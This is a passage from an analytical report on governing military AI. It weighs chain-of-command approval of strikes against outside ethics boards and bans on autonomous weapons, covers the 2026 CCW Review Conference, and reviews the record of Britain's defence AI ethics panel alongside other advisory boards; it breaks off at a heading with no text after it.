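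Clear responsibility makes a commander careful only if somebody is likely to investigate and punish a failure. When months pass after a strike like Minab without an official account, a commander who alone approved the order faces less risk than supporters of this argument assume. Autonomous weapons make responsibility harder to assign, with or without a board. TecnoAndroid's *Armi autonome, il Regno Unito apre all'uccisione senza controllo umano*, an article on the British debate, raises the question of whether a court would try the programmer, the officer who deployed the weapon or the company that built it. It also reports that Jessica Dorsey, the legal scholar who described the targeting cycle, thinks reducing human oversight could put significant pressure on existing accountability rules.

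Outside review can leave responsibility clear if the reviewer can only object to a strike or refuse it. The commander still orders every strike that takes place and is fully responsible for it, while the reviewer is responsible for any strike it stops. Hegseth's rule that whoever refuses must sign an explanation would suit such a reviewer well. If a board instead certifies that a strike is lawful, the commander can use the certificate to avoid responsibility.

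Military lawyers already work in roughly this way, advising while the commander decides. NSPM-11 also uses some scrutiny from outside a department. Agency heads who keep a contractor with a record of breaching its policies must personally report the exception, in writing, to two presidential advisers within 30 days. Those advisers serve the same president, so they are only slightly independent, but nobody thinks their involvement removes the agency head's responsibility. Outside advice still has a drawback, since a commander who followed an outsider's bad advice would have a better excuse than one who had acted alone.

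### Whether existing review is enough

One argument for keeping approval within the chain of command is that an ethics board would mostly repeat other people's work. The law of war already binds commanders, lawyers advise them, and engineers test the equipment. NSPM-11 adds "rigorous" testing and verification. It gave the defence and intelligence agencies 120 days to submit standard methods for that testing and verification, and it requires an annual review of the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. The counter-drone memo applies the same reasoning about duplication when it bars the services from repeating a safety review for the same system and use, unless a material change creates a new risk.

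The case for keeping approval within the chain of command would be more persuasive if the department treated its own reviews as fixed. Hegseth's January strategy lists testing and certification among the areas where officials must eliminate "blockers", and it sets up a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not written into statute. In a speech quoted in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth said the department now treats such barriers as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences". A commander may therefore receive software that skipped a check the commander assumes was done.

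The GAO's survey of ten AI projects gives mixed support for existing review. Most of the teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the Pentagon's responsible-AI guidelines, so internal guidance has some effect even when it is only a memo. But according to KJZZ, the GAO also found that the Pentagon is unlikely to fill the vacant posts in the office that teaches those guidelines. The April doctrine also leaves a gap, because it calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on AI-enhanced decisions without providing them.

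Existing review may also miss the most important software. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software which combines sensor feeds, selects targets and decides when to strike should itself count as a weapon system. Until regulators accept that, a reviewer can approve a drone without examining the program that controls where it goes. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) says that NSPM-11 gives only "lip service" to keeping AI consistent with constitutional rights and privacy law, though this criticism concerns Americans' rights more than targeting. Because officials can waive some reviews, there is reason to put those reviews into law, which Congress could do without creating a board.

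### Who has the right to decide

Voters can remove a president who uses force badly, but not the members of an independent ethics board. Ethicists also disagree about war, so whoever picks the board's members strongly influences its decisions. *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, the White House fact sheet on NSPM-11, traces military authority from voters, through the president they elect, down to the soldier. The memorandum, which followed the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over limits on military use, applies the same principle to companies by requiring that no supplier be able to disable or block an AI system on which the forces depend.

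This is a strong objection to a veto held by unelected people. It is much weaker against an advisory board, because a minister can reject the advice and defend that choice in public. It is weakest against a body that Congress creates, because voters elect Congress too, although the fact sheet leaves Congress out of its chain from people to president to soldier.

The plans for Autonomous Warfare Command raise the same problem. A new unified command needs authorisation by statute, and Project Agincourt's leaders intend to consult Congress by the end of December. But they also state in their memo of 30 November that if Congress does not legislate, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). They want the command to begin operating by 1 October 2027. An argument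 from democratic control should count against bypassing the legislature as well as against deferring to ethicists.

Voters also need to know what they are judging. The Pentagon has not released the April doctrine, and the latest public edition dates from 2018. An outside board that published its findings could help voters hold the elected government to account, even if the board had no power to stop anything.

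Britain's Ministry of Defence began reviewing its rules on autonomous systems in February 2026 because it considered them out of date, according to TecnoAndroid. A new government under Andy Burnham has since committed more strongly to its ambitions for military AI. *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026) argues that limits should accompany these ambitions. Ministers who answer to Parliament may well have the right to relax the requirement for human involvement, but an adviser from outside the ministry might help them judge whether doing so would be wise.

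### If the software makes fewer mistakes

David Omand, a former head of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, has changed his mind about autonomous weapons. In 2014 he chaired a University of Birmingham commission that doubted whether such weapons could tell civilians from combatants or apply the rule of proportionality. He now thinks AI can assess the same things as a drone operator, including whether the target is legitimate, whether the operator has identified it correctly and whether civilians would die. Vesti.bg's *Роботи с морал* reports this from his interview with the Guardian. Omand wants engineers to put the ethics that armed forces already use into a form a machine can apply. People would supervise the system without authorising each attack.

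If Omand is right, a board that delays a more accurate system by a year is responsible for a year of avoidable deaths. That is a serious moral harm, and a board that considered only the dangers of fielding a system would miss it. NSPM-11 makes a similar claim about precision but gives no figures. In May, a Ukrainian drone hit an oil facility in Latvia by mistake. TecnoAndroid mentions Russian jamming of the drone's autonomous systems as one possible explanation, so the incident is weak evidence about accuracy in general.

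A lower error rate may not mean fewer dead civilians. If software halves the share of strikes that are mistakes but lets a force attack ten times as many targets, the number of mistaken strikes rises fivefold. Recognising a rocket launcher is also a different skill from judging whether the expected civilian deaths would be excessive. Someone has to compare the software with human crews on both tasks before anyone can call it more ethical. An outside board could make that comparison and recommend wider use of a system that proved safer.

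### What evidence would decide it

Much of the dispute over delay concerns facts that armed forces could record: how long each target remained available, how long each approval took and what happened after a refusal. Hegseth's "risk of inaction" reports should supply some of this information for counter-drone equipment, but they cover only the harm from refusing or delaying approval. A fair comparison also needs records of civilians harmed after approval was given. *Autonomous military targeting* (Overton, 2026) criticises the British defence ministry for failing to record civilian harm. Without those records, neither ministers nor their critics can show whether AI has made strikes safer.

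An exercise could test the extra approver more directly. Organisers would plant known errors in a list of targets, send a random half of the list to an outside reviewer, and count the errors caught, the valid targets refused and the hours lost. If the reviewer found few errors that the commander's own staff had missed, the case for leaving approval with commanders would be much stronger. If the reviewer found many such errors without lengthening planning, delay would no longer be a valid objection for fixed sites, though it would still be one for missile defence.

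The claim about responsibility is harder to test. Investigators would need to compare how often commanders escape discipline after unlawful strikes in forces with and without outside review. No experiment can settle who has the right to decide, but a legislature could meet much of the democratic objection by voting on the reviewer's powers and keeping the ability to withdraw them.

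## The case that boards and approvals are no substitute for a ban

A vote in the legislature would not satisfy people who want states to prohibit certain military uses of AI. They argue that some uses, above all letting machines choose people as targets, are wrong whoever approves them. Even a perfect board could not answer that moral objection. They also make a political prediction, that a weak ethics board will make a weapon look respectable without being able to stop it. A board with real power might avoid this problem.

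### When a machine chooses a person

Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, object to autonomous weapons even if, as Omand now hopes, they prove more precise than weapons under human control. The law of war permits soldiers to attack a lawful target but does not oblige them to. A sniper who sees an enemy soldier washing in a stream may decide to let him live. An autonomous weapon that attacks whatever fits its target profile uses force to the full extent the law allows. Shany and Shereshevsky consider the freedom to hold back essential to human dignity and to keeping some humanity in war, so they think a weapon that removes it is wrong even if every strike is lawful.

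An ethics board that approves such a weapon cannot restore this freedom, because it decides months earlier and never sees the man in the stream. Someone who approves each strike could restore it, provided they see the individual target and may refuse for any reason. The argument therefore counts against relying on approval of the weapon system, but gives some support to human approval of every strike. Shany and Shereshevsky also ask how far the argument extends to decision-support software. Critics fear that people defer to such software so much that their control is only nominal.

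The argument depends on soldiers having more freedom than they often do, since refusing a lawful order to fire can end in a court martial. Soldiers who are free to show mercy are also free to take revenge. And if autonomous weapons did kill fewer civilians, some people would die so that soldiers could keep that choice. A state could program its weapons to hold fire more often than the law requires, which might save lives, but nobody would have decided to spare a particular person. The central question is whether that matters enough to justify extra deaths, and measuring error rates can't answer it.

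The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) relies more on risk. The CCW is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which autonomous weapons could target people without a significant risk of unlawful killing. The victims might be civilians, or combatants whom the law protects because they are wounded, sick or surrendering. Police forces might later adopt the weapons, although human rights law allows them to use force only as a last resort. Criminals and armed groups might also acquire them.

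Engineers could weaken part of this case by showing that a weapon reliably recognises surrender, but they could not answer the moral objection an ICRC expert made in JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026), that such weapons reduce human life to "data, algorithm, sensor and machine operations".

### Full bans, and bans with regulation

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, has called for a global ban on autonomous weapons, which he described as "morally repugnant". But the joint appeal that he and the ICRC's president issued in August 2026 asks for a mixture of bans and restrictions rather than a blanket ban, according to ICTJ's *UN and Red Cross Step Up Call for International Rules* (2026). The appeal identifies the autonomous targeting of humans as the "moral red line".

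Most of the organised campaign takes a similar position. Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of civil society groups, wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, and to restrict the rest, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). In *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (Human Rights Watch, 2026), Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots jointly ask for a new CCW protocol that prohibits some systems and regulates others.

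The ICRC's draft wording would ban weapons triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of a person, which resembles the definition in the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel landmines. It would also ban any weapon whose target profile represents people. Forces could use other autonomous weapons only against objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. This would exclude the ICRC's example of a civilian bus that briefly carried troops, because the bus may be carrying civilians again when the weapon finds it.

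Drone Wars UK, a British campaign group, objects to much more than autonomous weapons. Its *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing* (2026) rejects the idea that military AI can be made "ethical" and calls for resistance to the rush to deploy it, including in targeting software such as Maven. Part of its reasoning is that at 1,000 targets a day, even a hypothetical error rate of 1% could mean ten incidents with civilian casualties a day.

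Under the mixed position, a board could review the permitted weapons but not the prohibited ones. If Drone Wars UK is right, an ethics board should not be asked to review military uses of AI, because its approval implies that these uses can be ethical.

### Does a weak board lend respectability?

According to the respectability argument, a minister facing demands for a ban can point out that an ethics board has reviewed the weapon. Some legislators who would have voted for the ban then wait for the board's next report, and engineers with doubts stay on the project. If the board can only advise, the weapon enters service on schedule and with less opposition than it would have met without the board.

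In *Killer Robots* (2021), Human Rights Watch makes a version of this argument about diplomacy. It opposed voluntary measures that would create no new law because it thought they would make it easier for autonomous weapons to be widely developed and used. The United States had proposed that states spend two years considering a code of conduct. A national ethics board is a different institution, so this objection supports the respectability argument only by analogy.

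The claim makes a testable prediction that a weak board will reduce opposition to a weapon without reducing its use. A survey experiment could test the effect on opposition. Researchers would describe the same autonomous weapon to randomly assigned groups. One group would be told nothing about a board, another that an advisory board had reviewed the weapon, and a third that a board with a veto had approved it. Participants would then say whether they supported the weapon and whether they supported a treaty against it. If the advisory board raised support for the weapon as much as the board with a veto did, people would be treating the advisory board as a restraint even though it could not block the weapon.

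Testing what governments do is harder. Investigators could record when a country created its board, how its votes on autonomous weapons at the UN changed afterwards, and whether ministers cited the board when they refused new limits. They would also need to count the projects the board changed or stopped. But governments that worry about ethics may be more likely both to create boards and to support treaties, which would hide any damage the boards did. Few defence ethics boards exist to compare. Britain's replacement of its AI ethics panel with an "expert" group, which Drone Wars UK criticises, counts slightly against the argument, since a ministry that valued the panel as cover had a reason to keep it.

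Even if the tests confirmed the prediction, the remedy might be a stronger board rather than a ban. A weak treaty could have the same problem, because a protocol that only restated existing law would let governments say they had dealt with autonomous weapons. The ICRC wants its extra provisions partly to prevent this.

### What the 2026 Review Conference decided

CCW member states hold a review conference every five years. At the previous one, in December 2021, they agreed only to discuss possible measures for ten days in 2022. Human Rights Watch counted 40 countries that wanted new international law at the time. By August 2026, the count in Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) had reached 130, though the two groups may have counted differently.

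The conference of November 2026 had more to work with, because in September an expert group had agreed by consensus on elements for a possible agreement. These included a definition of these weapons and a statement that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement. Human Rights Watch (2026) blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening the text. The final version lost its references to ethical considerations and to the design and development of weapons. It also lost the references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, which the ICRC had asked states to keep. Engineers would need to test these properties before anyone could judge whether a weapon was under control.

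Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed that the conference open negotiations on binding rules. The delegates instead agreed, early on Saturday 21 November, to spend two more years working on a possible accord, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), an Associated Press report. The Swiss diplomat who chaired the conference told AFP that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate" and accepted "elaborate" in its place, according to Blick's *A Genève, 128 Etats posent les bases d'un cadre*. The experts will also recommend whether the result should be legally binding.

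Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate one. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down". The mandate is stronger than the 2021 one because states are now supposed to produce an instrument, but no country has accepted a new limit on any weapon.

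The CCW works by consensus, so one country can block an agreement. Stop Killer Robots points to another route, under Article 8 of the convention. If one or more countries propose a protocol and a majority of the parties (65 or more) agree, the UN must convene a negotiating conference. Human Rights Watch reported a Stop Killer Robots count of 70 parties in favour of negotiations by September. Some of them may not want to start without the main military powers, which could refuse to join any resulting agreement. Supporters answer that the treaties against landmines and cluster munitions also came from independent processes.

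### What Trump and Xi reportedly agreed

Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Geneva conference. The next day the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that they had agreed humans should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". SI, or "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. Bessent also described the agreement more narrowly in the same interview, as a rule that "no major military operation" should begin without human involvement, according to the Reuters report *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* in The Straits Times.

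The first version would cover a strike on a single lorry, while the second might cover only the decision to start a campaign, after which weapons could choose their own targets. China's official account is vaguer than either. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes a report by the state news agency Xinhua that Xi said the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control". The Xinhua text that Rediff quotes does not mention military decisions.

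*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how the understanding would work. The understanding does not ban any weapon, and "involved" is a low standard, since it covers an operator who approves everything on the screen. It may still have some political use, because an American or Chinese official who proposes removing people from major decisions would now have to explain the conflict with what Bessent announced.

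### What a ban would leave undone

People who favour boards can reply that a board could start examining autonomous weapons now, before there is a treaty. The Geneva talks may last until 2028, and governments would then need time to ratify any treaty. Stop Killer Robots itself warns that forces are already deploying these weapons, for example in Ukraine. Anyone who accepts the respectability argument will worry that boards meant to be temporary would become permanent, which is a reason to find out whether the argument is true.

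A treaty would also need national bodies to apply it. The ICRC wants states to test autonomous weapons in realistic and varied conditions and to make sure that users can anticipate and limit their effects. Somebody in each country would have to run those tests and decide whether a weapon had passed. Reviewers would also have to decide difficult cases under the bans, such as whether a target profile that describes a motorcycle also represents its rider. Stop Killer Robots (2026) accepts part of this point, and in a March statement to the expert group it welcomed further measures on accountability in the draft. A board that applied a treaty would be in a stronger position than one that wrote its own standards, because its ministry could not lawfully waive the ban.

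The most serious gap in the proposed bans is decision support. Sari's *Target Selection by Machines* (Lieber Institute, 2026) calls the capacity to select a target without human intervention the "definitional core" of an autonomous weapon. Most of the proposed bans therefore don't cover software that proposes a target for a person to approve. Stop Killer Robots cites reported civilian harm from military AI in Iran and Gaza as a reason for urgency, but much of the AI used in those wars was decision support. A treaty against autonomous weapons could take effect without changing how American military staff use Maven.

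The experts' definition covers any set of weapons and other technology "operating together" that could find, choose and attack a target without an operator stepping in. Sari points out in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that, read literally, this could include a sensor or a piece of analytical software merely because it might feed data to an autonomous weapon. States might then have to give it an Article 36 review. He thinks it unclear whether the experts meant this, and the definition would still not cover software that only ever advises people.

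The ICRC's general principle is broader than its treaty proposal. Its president, Mirjana Spoljaric, told the UN Security Council on 24 November that no weapon, technology or method of war should put the fighting beyond human control (ICRC, 2026). SIPRI (2025), a peace research institute in Stockholm, recommends that states consider separate international talks on decision support. Unless such talks produce an agreement, any additional check on software like Maven will have to come from the countries that use it.

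## What defence and company ethics boards have achieved

In March 2021 Britain's Ministry of Defence convened a panel of officials and outside experts to advise on the ethics of military AI. The panel met eleven times before the end of 2025. It influenced the wording of the ministry's AI principles and got officials to ask some project teams how they were applying the principles. The ministry's list of the panel's achievements includes no weapon, targeting software or operation that changed because of the panel's advice.

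Some boards outside defence have had clearer effects on products. Axon, the American company that makes Tasers, kept facial recognition out of its police body cameras for years after its ethics board advised against it. That board was also only advisory, and most of its members resigned in 2022 after the company overrode them on armed drones.

### The British panel's terms

The Ministry of Defence's terms of reference gave the panel no decision-making power, and the ministry did not treat it as a formal board. The permanent secretary, the ministry's most senior civil servant, was to chair the meetings and be responsible for advising ministers on AI ethics policy. Outside members joined by invitation and sat with four more officials, including the chief scientific adviser and a senior military officer. The permanent secretary also decided whether a conflict of interest should keep someone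 off the panel.

Members depended on the ministry for most of what they knew about its projects. Its AI policy unit prepared the briefing and evidence for each meeting and could send the papers as little as 48 hours ahead. The panel would normally meet no more than once a quarter, and the ministry expected each member to spend about two hours a quarter on these meetings. Officials kept minutes but did not plan to publish them, although anyone could request them under freedom of information law. Members could talk publicly about defence AI in general terms, but not about the panel's discussions.

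The ministry therefore appointed, chaired and briefed the panel, and could close it. The outside members were more independent than the panel itself, since they had careers elsewhere. Richard Moyes, for example, runs Article 36, a group that campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons. He attended in October 2021 and still did in December 2025, so the ministry was willing to keep a critic on the panel.

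Other members had closer ties to defence. The Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Members* (2024) lists an engineer from BAE Systems, Britain's largest arms company. Drone Wars UK's *MoD's AI ethics panel expert tells Lord's Committee* reports that Mariarosaria Taddeo, an Oxford professor of digital ethics, received research funding from the ministry's science laboratory. Taddeo was still one of the panel's most outspoken members, so funding is a poor guide to how freely a person will speak.

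The chair had a more direct conflict of interest. Paul Lincoln, who chaired the panel in 2023 and 2024 as second permanent secretary, told a House of Lords committee that he had overall responsibility to ministers for implementing the defence AI strategy, according to a UK Parliament transcript. He was therefore in charge of delivering what the panel scrutinised. One advantage was that members could put their objections directly to an official with the authority to act on them.

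### From draft principles to real projects

The panel spent its first two meetings, both in March 2021, on draft ethical principles. By its third meeting, on 7 October, officials reported "minor wording changes" in response to members' written comments, according to the Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel* (2021). The government later told Parliament that the panel had been "instrumental" in developing the principles.

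Both descriptions could be accurate. The October minutes cover only the changes that followed the written comments, and members may have achieved more in the March discussions. Anyone with the first draft could compare it with the principles the ministry published in June 2022. In 2023 Taddeo told the Lords committee that members had so far only received drafts and given feedback on them.

Members also asked the ministry in October 2021 to check that its existing AI projects were following the principles. They were shown no results until September 2023, when they heard about workshops that officials and the government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation had held with three project teams. One team worked on surveillance and reconnaissance, another on command and control, and the third on predicting the redeployment of service personnel. The Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel*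 (2023) records that all three took the ethical risks seriously but needed more guidance on when and how to consider them. The centre recommended tools such as model cards, which ARI now wants American suppliers to provide.

These workshops are the panel's best-documented effect on the ministry's practice. The minutes of the next meeting, in January 2024, describe the continuing work with project teams as recommended by the panel. They do not show that any of the three teams changed its software, and two of the projects had little or no connection with the use of force.

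At that January meeting the panel examined one research project in more detail, a drone system that would help medics decide which casualties to treat first. Peter Lee, a panel member who teaches applied ethics at the University of Portsmouth, presented it. His team filled in an ethics checklist at regular intervals during development. Members asked how to stop medics deferring to the machine and how the system would cope in contested airspace. The same questions would be useful for a weapon, but Lee had volunteered this project, and it was designed to save lives.

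The panel did not show the excessive caution that defenders of the chain of command fear from outsiders. According to minutes obtained by Drone Wars UK, one member argued in July 2022 that principles "couldn't be seen as obstacles". Drone Wars UK responded that principles are pointless if they never get in the way. In December 2025 members urged the ministry to consider the ethical risks of not using AI and to present ethics as something that helps people decide faster. But the panel is only advisory, so this is weak evidence of how its members would act if they could stop a project and might later be blamed for approving it.

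### Too little time

The panel met in about half of the 20 quarters between the start of 2021 and the end of 2025. At two hours a meeting, its members would have spent 22 hours together in almost five years, and some meetings were shorter. Taddeo told the Lords that in an hour and a half the experts "did not even scratch the surface" of many issues.

The gaps between meetings also made the advice late. The fourth meeting came nine months after the third, and the fifth about nine months after that. Drone Wars UK took the gaps as a sign that senior officials were losing interest, and pointed out that the chair had passed from the permanent secretary to the second permanent secretary and then to a director general. The move to less senior chairs was not steady, though, because the second permanent secretary chaired the sixth and seventh meetings and, according to the Ministry of Defence's *MOD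 AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes* (2025), welcomed members to the tenth in February 2025.

The panel then did not meet for more than nine months. In the meantime the government published its Strategic Defence Review, which made AI central to its plans for the armed forces. When members met on 3 December, six months after the review was published, they called it a missed opportunity because it contained too little about Britain's responsibility for shaping the law and norms on military AI. The Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2025) show that the chief scientific adviser was standing in as chair and that the ministry had not confirmed who would take over. Members asked to meet more often, and officials promised a schedule.

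That 90-minute meeting was also the most relevant to lethal force. Alexander Blanchard, who co-wrote the study comparing autonomous weapons with decision support, argued that a mistake by targeting software causes harm only if a person accepts it and acts on it, so safeguards should make the software easy to challenge or ignore. Members added that software used well before a strike can shape the decision without anyone noticing. They suggested that future doctrine should track where different AI systems had informed a series of smaller decisions, and who had checked them.

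This advice was informed and addressed a current problem, but it was general. In mid-January 2026 the ministry gave 26 companies four-year contracts to develop decision-support software for Asgard, a programme to help British forces find and strike targets faster. Computer Weekly's *UK MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems* (2026) reports that the ministry has put its funding for Asgard at more than £1 billion. Asgard does not appear in the minutes of the December meeting, held weeks before the ministry signed the contracts, though members may have discussed it privately.

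### Secrecy, and the Lords committee

Members had asked for more openness from early on. In October 2021 they told the ministry that it should publish their names, and it did the following June. They had less success with the minutes. Taddeo told the Lords committee that members raised transparency "whenever we meet".

Lord Browne, a former defence secretary on that committee, asked whether any academics on the panel had received ministry funding. He also asked how often the panel had met, because he could find nothing about its advice. The public could not tell whether the ministry had followed that advice or merely mentioned that the panel existed. Drone Wars UK then used freedom of information law to obtain papers from the first five meetings, some with the discussion blacked out.

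In their December 2023 report, the Lords said they had not found transparency and challenge to be central to the government's approach, although the government said they were. They recommended that the ministry publish the panel's terms of reference, members, agendas and minutes, along with an annual report on transparency. They also wanted the panel to review how the ethical principles applied in armed conflict and to cover AI in autonomous weapons.

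The government replied two months later in *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (Ministry of Defence, 2024). It accepted that it had more to do and promised to publish the minutes of the panel's first six meetings, which it did in 2024. It agreed with the Lords about what the panel should cover, but said the existing terms already allowed this. It was still considering whether independent experts could examine sensitive military uses, so the panel might be allowed to discuss weapons in principle without seeing the details of any.

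The Lords do not deserve all the credit for the published minutes. Officials agreed to publish the minutes of future meetings in September 2023, after the Lords had begun asking questions but before their report came out. Members had been asking for more openness for two years. The inquiry and the freedom of information requests seem to have quickly achieved what the members' polite requests had not, though the timing does not prove which mattered most.

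The government's reply also bears on the claim that weak boards lend respectability to the weapons they review. The government called the panel "independent" and cited it as evidence that Britain encouraged challenge. When the Lords asked ministers to engage with the public on autonomous weapons, the government replied that the ministry did not usually consult the public at large, and named the panel as one way it heard different views. The panel thus partly replaced public debate, at a time when the public could not read its minutes. However, the government did not cite the panel when it refused to adopt a definition of autonomous weapons. Its stated reason was that campaigners would use an official definition as the starting point for a ban.

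### The stronger board that Britain did not create

At the October 2021 meeting, members discussed whether an independent board could check that defence projects were following the principles. Taddeo later developed this into a proposal for a board that would have more power than the panel and would set the minimum ethical standard for each use of AI, with stricter thresholds for riskier uses. Taddeo told the Lords that such a body should have "a stick", meaning the power to veto or review operations, and should itself meet high standards of transparency.

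Officials called this work a "useful vision" in January 2024 and said they were considering its lessons, according to the Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel* (2024). Later that year the ministry instead published a detailed internal policy that made its own people responsible for assurance. Seventeen parts of the ministry and its associated organisations, including the army, navy and air force, each nominated a senior officer for responsible AI.

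These officers submit annual statements on whether their organisation has the right policies, training and procedures. *Laying the Groundwork* (Ministry of Defence, 2025), a summary of their work, says that they do not test or certify AI systems and that local project leaders manage most of the risks. It describes the officers' work as being at a "formative stage". Officers inside the organisation have an advantage over a panel that meets twice a year, because they can find out which systems exist and tell people to fix a process. But an officer who reports that a project is unsafe may be criticising the work of close colleagues or superiors.

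The same report unintentionally gives some indication of the panel's influence. In February 2024, after six meetings, the government credited the panel with helping to develop the principles, advising on the AI strategy, reviewing draft policy, suggesting good practice and examining case studies. In October 2025, after ten meetings, the ministry listed the same achievements in almost the same words. Officials may simply have copied the paragraph, but it would have been a good place to mention any major decision the panel had changed in the intervening 20 months.

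### The 2026 replacement

Around September 2026, Drone Wars UK reported that the ministry had replaced the panel with an AI Expert Advisory Group, and remarked that the ministry apparently preferred experts to ethics. It did not report the new group's members, its terms or the reason for the change. In August, a Ministry of Defence web page still described the old panel in the present tense and did not name a successor.

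The new name alone does not show that the group will ignore ethics. Engineers who can test software might catch problems that philosophers would miss, and the old panel already included both. The new group's independence depends on who chairs it, who chooses its members and whether it publishes its advice. The ministry may or may not have improved on the old panel in these respects.

The ministry has closed bodies more formal than the AI panel when it decided it no longer needed them. In November 2025 it shut a scientific committee that advised on the medical effects of less-lethal weapons. *MOD Arm's Length Bodies Reforms* (2026), a statement to Parliament, presents the closure as part of a programme to cut duplication and return policy oversight to ministers' control. Parliament received this explanation five months after the closure. The statement does not mention the AI panel, which the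 ministry had never treated as a formal board.

Other parts of the British government have set up their ethics bodies differently. The Government Digital Service's *GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel*, which first met in March 2026, has an independent chair and 14 outside members. The Home Office's *Artificial intelligence and emerging technologies working group* (2025) gives an ethics group at the interior ministry a duty to hold the department to account for considering ethics before it introduces new systems. Neither body deals with military secrets, so an outside chair is easier to accept, but secrecy does not explain why the defence panel could meet only every few months.

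Meanwhile the ministry has been trying to adopt AI faster. In June 2026 it launched a taskforce to get AI tools to the armed forces, beginning with intelligence processing and military planning. The UK Government's *New taskforce to put AI on the UK's frontline* announced that the taskforce would have exemptions from standard financial and procedural controls, but did not specify whether the exemptions cover any ethical checks.

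### How other boards compare

None of the boards in the table could stop a project on its own authority. They differed more in what they were allowed to see and how their members could put pressure on the decision-makers.

| Board | Who appoints members | What they examine | Main source of pressure | Clearest effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British AI ethics panel | Defence ministry | Draft policy and a few case studies | Access to senior officials | Workshops on how projects apply the principles |
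| France's Defence Ethics Committee | Armed forces minister | Broad questions about new technology | Published opinions | A line between fully and partly autonomous weapons |
| NATO's Data and AI Review Board | Member governments | Shared standards | Agreement among allies | Work on a certification standard |
| US Defense Innovation Board | Pentagon | Department-wide policy | Prominent members and public meetings | Five principles, adopted with changes |
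| Google's 2019 council | Google | Nothing, as it never met | None | None |
| Axon's ethics board | Axon | Products in development | Public reports and resignations | No facial recognition on body cameras from 2019 |
| West Midlands data ethics committee | Elected commissioner and police chief | Individual police algorithms | Published advice | Public questions about a reoffending model |

### Boards that write principles

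The Defense Innovation Board, a Pentagon-appointed group of technology experts, had far more time than the British panel. It spent 15 months on its principles for military AI, consulted more than 100 people, held public hearings and ran a wargame that drew on classified information. In October 2019 it produced 12 recommendations and five principles, under which AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable.

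Board members were still arguing over the wording on the last day. The draft principle on governability called for systems that could detect unintended harm and "disengage or deactivate". According to Breaking Defense, the computer scientist Danny Hillis felt strongly that the text should include the word "human", so the board changed it to "human or automated" disengagement. The new wording allowed either a person or a machine to shut a system down, but made clear that designers had to consider both.

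The Pentagon adopted the board's five principles in February 2020, with changes. It dropped the phrase "human or automated". The board had also wanted people to remain responsible for the outcomes of AI systems, whereas the adopted version covers their development, deployment and use. The board persuaded the Pentagon to accept most of its framework, but the Pentagon changed the wording that might matter most after a mistaken strike.

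Ties to Google and the Pentagon limited the board's independence in a different way. Eric Schmidt, a former chairman of Google, led the board, and another member worked for the company. After three years of research, the board called the Pentagon a "deeply ethical organization". This may have been a sincere conclusion, but reviewers do not usually speak this way of the department that appointed them. In early 2021 a new defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, removed the members of dozens of Pentagon advisory boards, including this one, while he reviewed whether the department needed the boards.

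The Pentagon's later guidelines on responsible AI built on the board's work, yet the GAO's 2026 survey found projects that did not align with those guidelines. The board's influence on written policy was a poor predictor of what project teams would do, though the board can hardly be blamed for how officials behaved seven years later.

France's defence ethics committee has 18 members, including military officers, lawyers, doctors and academics. In an opinion published in April 2021, it advised France to reject fully autonomous lethal weapons, which could act outside any human chain of command. This confirmed existing policy, since the minister who created the committee had promised in 2019 that France would not let machines decide whom to kill. The committee accepted partly autonomous weapons under certain conditions, so officials could continue developing them.

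French diplomats later used a similar distinction in the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons. The committee therefore probably influenced how France describes acceptable weapons, although diplomats and officials were working on the same problem themselves. Its opinion did not require France to cancel any weapon it was building. Supporters of a ban could argue that the committee made partial autonomy respectable, while supporters of boards could reply that it set a public limit which a future minister would find awkward to breach.

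NATO's board is different because member governments nominate its experts. In 2023 it began work on a certification standard for responsible AI, which NATO hoped to finish by the end of that year. British officials reported in January 2024 that the board had made progress, and they expected the standard to help allies use one another's systems. A shared certificate could have more force than a list of principles if governments refused to buy software without it, but each government would decide whether to adopt that rule.

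### Companies that lost their advisers

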